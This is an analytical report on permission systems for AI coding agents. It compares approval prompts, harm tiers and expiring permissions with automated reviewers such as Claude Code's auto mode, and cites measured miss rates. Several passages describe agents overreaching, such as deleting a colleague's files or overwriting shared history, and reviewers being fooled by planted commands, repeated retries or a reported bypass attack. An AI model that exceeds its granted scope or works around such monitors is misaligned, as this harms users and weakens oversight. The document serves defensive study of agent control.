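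These figures probably combine the cost of a careful review with the results of a careless one. The $50 pays for five checks of seven minutes each, and someone who spends seven minutes on a production change should catch much more than a tester clicking through prompts. If the reviewer takes only ten seconds, the five prompts cost about $1.20 and the total is $779. At that price, the firm should keep the prompts, but they still let through $778 of harm a week.

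The value of an approval prompt depends on whether a company can get people to actually review the request. A named person who knows the production system could plausibly review five requests a week with care, though nobody seems to have tested this with AI agents. A developer probably wouldn't give the same five requests that care if they appeared among hundreds of others.

Weak checking matters most when a company has given an agent broad access because a person must approve any serious action. In the first example, the retailer expects to lose $121 a week if the agent can do everything but must ask before changing the live database. If reviewers stop 13.6% of the harm, the expected loss rises to $2,281. If the retailer withholds the database password and the ability to send mail, it still expects to lose $21, whether or not anyone reads the prompts.

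## What works better than one middle level?

A company can sort actions into a few tiers, remove unused permissions, let permissions expire, make administrators choose a level, or have a second model check what the agent does. These are alternatives to both a single moderate level and a $2,000 assessment of every action. They address different reasons for settling on a middling level, and some have much better evidence than others.

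### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

The software firm's assessment was expensive because it covered 72 combinations of tool, data and environment. An organization can get most of the same information by asking whether somebody can undo the action and whether it affects anyone besides the user.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these questions to weight the harm that an unnecessary action could do. The weights below are from the paper, and the last column is one way a firm could apply them.

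| Type of action | Example | Weight | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | Reading a file | 1 | Allow |
| Reversible, affects someone else | Moving a shared meeting | 3 | Allow and keep a record |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | Deleting a file with no backup | 9 | Send to an automated reviewer |
| Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money | Emailing a customer | 27 | Ask a person |

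Suppose the software firm asks the two questions about each of its 12 tools, once for reading, once for changes in the test environment and once for changes in the live environment. At five minutes each, the 36 judgements take three hours and cost $255. The firm would let the AI read and edit freely but require it to ask before sending outside messages or changing the live environment, as the full assessment recommended. If the firm adds one tool a month, upkeep costs about $5 a week. It recovers the $255 in three weeks, compared with 50 weeks to recover the cost of the full assessment.

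Tiers therefore work well for teams that use one level because assessment takes too much work. They are coarse, though, because the same tool can be used for both harmless and seriously harmful actions. In one task used by Sharma and colleagues, an agent has to update a standing rent payment with a tool that could also send a different payment to a stranger.

Sharma and colleagues tested various permission systems on 97 such tasks, using thousands of actions that the tasks didn't need. A list that permitted only the tools each task required still let through 36% of the unneeded actions, weighted by harm. A list that also fixed the exact details, such as the payment and the amount, let through 0.2%. In practice, nobody could write the second list without already knowing how to do the task.

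### Removing permissions that go unused

A company can use its records for some of the assessment by removing any permission that an agent hasn't used for, say, 90 days. This helps most where teams keep an old setting because nobody reviews it.

The danger is removing a permission that the agent needs only occasionally. If an agent uses a permission r times a year at random moments, the chance that a window of w days contains no use is e^(−rw/365). For a permission used four times a year, that chance is 37% with a 90-day window and about 2% with a full year. A cautious company would use the longer window, but unneeded permissions would then stay in place longer.

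Restricting an unused permission is less risky for an agent than for an ordinary cloud program, because a company can change the agent's permission from "allow" to "ask" instead of removing it. If the agent turns out to need the permission, someone has to answer one prompt, rather than repair a broken nightly job.

Sharma and colleagues found some indirect evidence that records help. They tested Permission Assistant, a system that predicts whether a user would allow an action. Without a history, it allowed 8.1% of unneeded actions, weighted by harm. With a history of decisions on other tasks, it allowed only 2.2%, but it also allowed fewer of the necessary actions, 88% instead of 96%.

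That history came from the benchmark's correct answers, but real records include mistakes. Agents sometimes pick a more powerful tool than they need, and tired users approve things they shouldn't. A system that removes unused permissions would keep these permissions because they had been used.

### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission ends unless somebody renews it, so forgetting about it makes the agent's access narrower. This reverses the usual effect of inertia.

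The retailer's busy agent has standing permission to delete the order database, which carries an expected loss of $1,000 a week. If the agent has that permission only for the two hours a week it needs it, and its mistakes fall evenly over time, the expected loss drops to about $12. Paying someone to spend ten minutes a week granting the permission adds $14. The real saving would be smaller, because an agent is more likely to damage a database while working on it.

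Some coding agents already limit certain permissions to a single action or command. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when a user overrides a refusal by Codex's automated reviewer, the approval covers that exact action for one retry, and the reviewer can still refuse it. In Claude Code's auto mode, when the reviewer approves a list of websites for a sandboxed command, the list applies only to that command.

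Sharma and colleagues ran the best test of narrowing access during a task. They tested Progent, a system that writes a list of permitted actions for each task and revises it as results come in, for example by limiting a tool to the file the agent has just found. When they turned off the revisions, the harm-weighted share of unneeded actions that Progent allowed rose by more than half with one model and by about a quarter with another. The revisions hardly changed the share of necessary actions it allowed, but they did make Progent inconsistent. It sometimes refused a legitimate action that it had allowed at another point in the same task.

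When a person has to renew each grant, shorter grants mean more prompts and more approval fatigue, so expiry works much better for rare, dangerous permissions than for routine ones.

### Making administrators choose

If the program won't start until an administrator has picked a level, nobody can keep a preset by accident. The choice seems to matter. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often agents did more than they were asked to when given harmless requests. The rate was 5.4% to 27.7% in three coding tools with permissive presets and 0.2% to 4.5% in one that asks before continuing. The rate for the model Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the tool. The tools differ in other ways too, so the presets may not account for the whole gap.

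But forcing people to choose a level could replace the default effect with the compromise effect, the tendency to pick the middle option, especially for an administrator who has never deployed an agent. People can also put off deciding by answering "ask", as participants who wrote their own rules mostly did.

Asking administrators for facts that they know and the vendor doesn't would probably work better. For example, the question "Which of these databases is live?" has no middle option.

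Claude Code has one small active choice of this kind. The first time an agent in auto mode tries to read a file outside the project, Claude Code prompts the user to choose whether to allow such reads from now on, block them from now on, or decide only about this one. The user has a concrete example to think about, as with phone prompts that appear while an app is in use. However, whoever happens to be at the keyboard answers in the middle of a task, and that answer can become a lasting rule.

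### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode combines tiers with an automated reviewer. Reads and searches mostly run without approval. Most edits inside the project folder do too, because the user can check them later and undo them through version control. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model that allows or blocks it.

The reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. But this means the reviewer may not know what an action refers to. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't look up whose job it is.

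A fast filter first marks each action as safe or suspicious, and leans towards suspicion. The model then reasons at more length about the suspicious ones. If it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

That limit matters because an agent can keep trying. If the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 30%. With 20 attempts, it is 90%.

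Auto mode also suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any program, such as the Python rules that many users have saved. Users who switched to it after years of clicking "don't ask again" may therefore have stricter permissions than before, even though they see fewer prompts.

This mainly reduces the effort of assessment, since the vendor does most of the sorting and the user doesn't have to do any up front. It doesn't reduce the appeal of a middle option, and because it is a preset, it benefits from the default effect.

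### How often the reviewer is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached.

| Stage | Ordinary actions it stopped | Overreaching actions it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The longer reasoning prevents about 800 needless blocks per 10,000 actions, but misses about five more of the 52 dangerous actions. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

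In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

By August, auto mode was blocking 89% of the commands planted in the tester study, compared with the 13.6% that the testers refused. Anthropic reports that the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Adding a person who reads prompts as these testers did would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

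Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

Anthropic's figures on real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode in those months, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

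OpenAI's reviewer for Codex checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent stopped to ask the user in only three cases. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

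### When nobody has told the reviewer the limits

Independent tests have produced much worse results than the vendors' own. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of attempted actions that exceeded what the task allowed, Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's 93%.

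The tasks were deliberately vague. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposes deleting a colleague's as well, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

A human might have approved many of these too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an agent had authority for each of 106 actions in invented office tasks, and answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings.

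Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Overreaching actions approved: before | After | Legitimate actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

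Claude Code's 67% here and 54% earlier come from the same 24 actions, so its reviewer's decisions depend partly on chance. The improvement is much larger than that 13-point difference.

The agents had overreached mostly because nobody had told them where to stop. When they repeated all the tasks with the added sentences, they didn't propose an action that went too far in any of the 384 runs. Codex also finished 99% of the tasks correctly, up from 34%.

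A stronger reviewing model did not make up for the lack of this information. Codex's reviewer approved 82 of 84 overreaching actions with the stronger model, up from 77 with the earlier one. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) ran a similar test of 11 agent setups on 100 pairs of tasks, each pair consisting of an authorized and an unauthorized version. The best setup got both versions right only about 60% of the time.

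Clear limits don't prevent every mistaken approval. Even with the added sentences, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions it had identified as having little authorization, usually because the effect was small or reversible. A company that sorts actions by reversibility alone would make the same mistake.

Yang and colleagues needed only eight such sentences for all 128 tasks. If a company spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take less than three hours and cost about $230, far less than assessing 72 cases. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answers, so they knew nothing was missing. A real company would forget some limits and have to update the others.

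The software firm's weekly cost depends heavily on these miss rates. Suppose reads and edits run freely, an automated reviewer checks messages and production changes, and its miss rate equals the share of harm it lets through. Excluding the cost of wrong blocks, the firm's weekly cost is $45 plus the miss rate times $1,050.

| Evidence for the miss rate | Miss rate | Weekly cost, to the nearest $10 |
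|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, limits stated | 8% | $130 |
| Anthropic, planted commands | 11% | $160 |
| Anthropic, real overreach | 17% | $220 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code, limits not stated | 54% | $610 |

Even the last figure is lower than the $733 the firm would pay if people checked those actions and stopped 45% of the harm. A person who carefully reviewed each production change might still do better than any of these.

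### Limiting what the agent can reach

Auto mode is less impressive at achieving least privilege. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, it let through 30% of the actions that tasks didn't need, weighted by harm, while four other systems let through 8% to 13%. It was also one of the least disruptive systems, lowering agents' task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points, while one of the other four lowered it by 35 to 46 points. But Progent, using the same reviewing model as auto mode, let through about 10% without lowering the completion rate, so a tighter system doesn't have to be disruptive.

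The tasks involved banking, travel and office work, while Anthropic designed auto mode for coding. Sharma and colleagues could also score auto mode only on the actions its agent agreed to attempt. Still, their results are a reason not to treat a reviewer as a replacement for limiting scope.

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's version of this argument, that nobody can steal passwords from the sandbox if they never enter it, whatever the agent does. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But when Anthropic made it the default, he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands and asked for independent confirmation that it resists attacks. He preferred to keep harmful data and tools out of the agent's reach.

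Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Less than three weeks later, an outside researcher reported getting past auto mode in 80% of tries with a different kind of attack (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). A fixed set of tests can't show how a reviewer will do against someone looking for its weaknesses, whereas withholding the database password from the AI protects the database even from attacks nobody has thought of yet.

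The main argument against relying on scope is upkeep. Anthropic's engineers call sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and some tasks need network access that breaks the isolation. The retailer also can't withhold the database password from an agent whose job is to update orders.

A company could instead divide the work between two agents, one with read-only access to answer questions and one with permission to change orders. Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more broadly than one that writes to the live system. With this split, the reviewer would have to judge only the second agent's riskier actions, much as Codex's sandbox leaves its reviewer with 7% of the work.

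### The case for a single level

A single level has advantages. A company can explain it to new employees in a sentence, and an auditor has one policy to check. If five teams each write 20 rules, someone has to review 100 rules instead of 20 and work out whether the differences are deliberate. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how a company can keep these settings in version control, so that everyone gets the same rules and changes leave a record. A single level also avoids the inconsistent configurations that practitioners surveyed by May and colleagues blamed for weaknesses.

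Garner Health is the clearest example. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that the company's engineers follow a standard sequence of steps, using auto mode throughout. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, said standard workflows and monitoring gave the company more confidence than letting everyone build their own. Anthropic published this account and those of two other customers, so all three are favourable to auto mode.

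Even so, people at all three companies make exceptions. Magnussen set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews each action himself when the agent comments on a colleague's code. At Gusto, a software company, Chad Kunsman switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand.

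These exceptions are personal habits or settings, not company rules, but they all cover actions that affect other people or are hard to undo. The three people chose roughly the same exceptions, presumably without having read a paper on harm tiers.

Vorwerck also reports that auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of one Gusto team's sessions, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include at least one wrong block.

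Habits like Kunsman's depend on people remembering to switch modes. A company could instead keep one level for everyone and write the same exceptions into its shared settings as rules that require a person's approval, even in auto mode. For the software firm with confidential messages, adding one such rule about outside messages to its middle level would cut the weekly cost from $1,595 to $155, as long as somebody reads the prompts.
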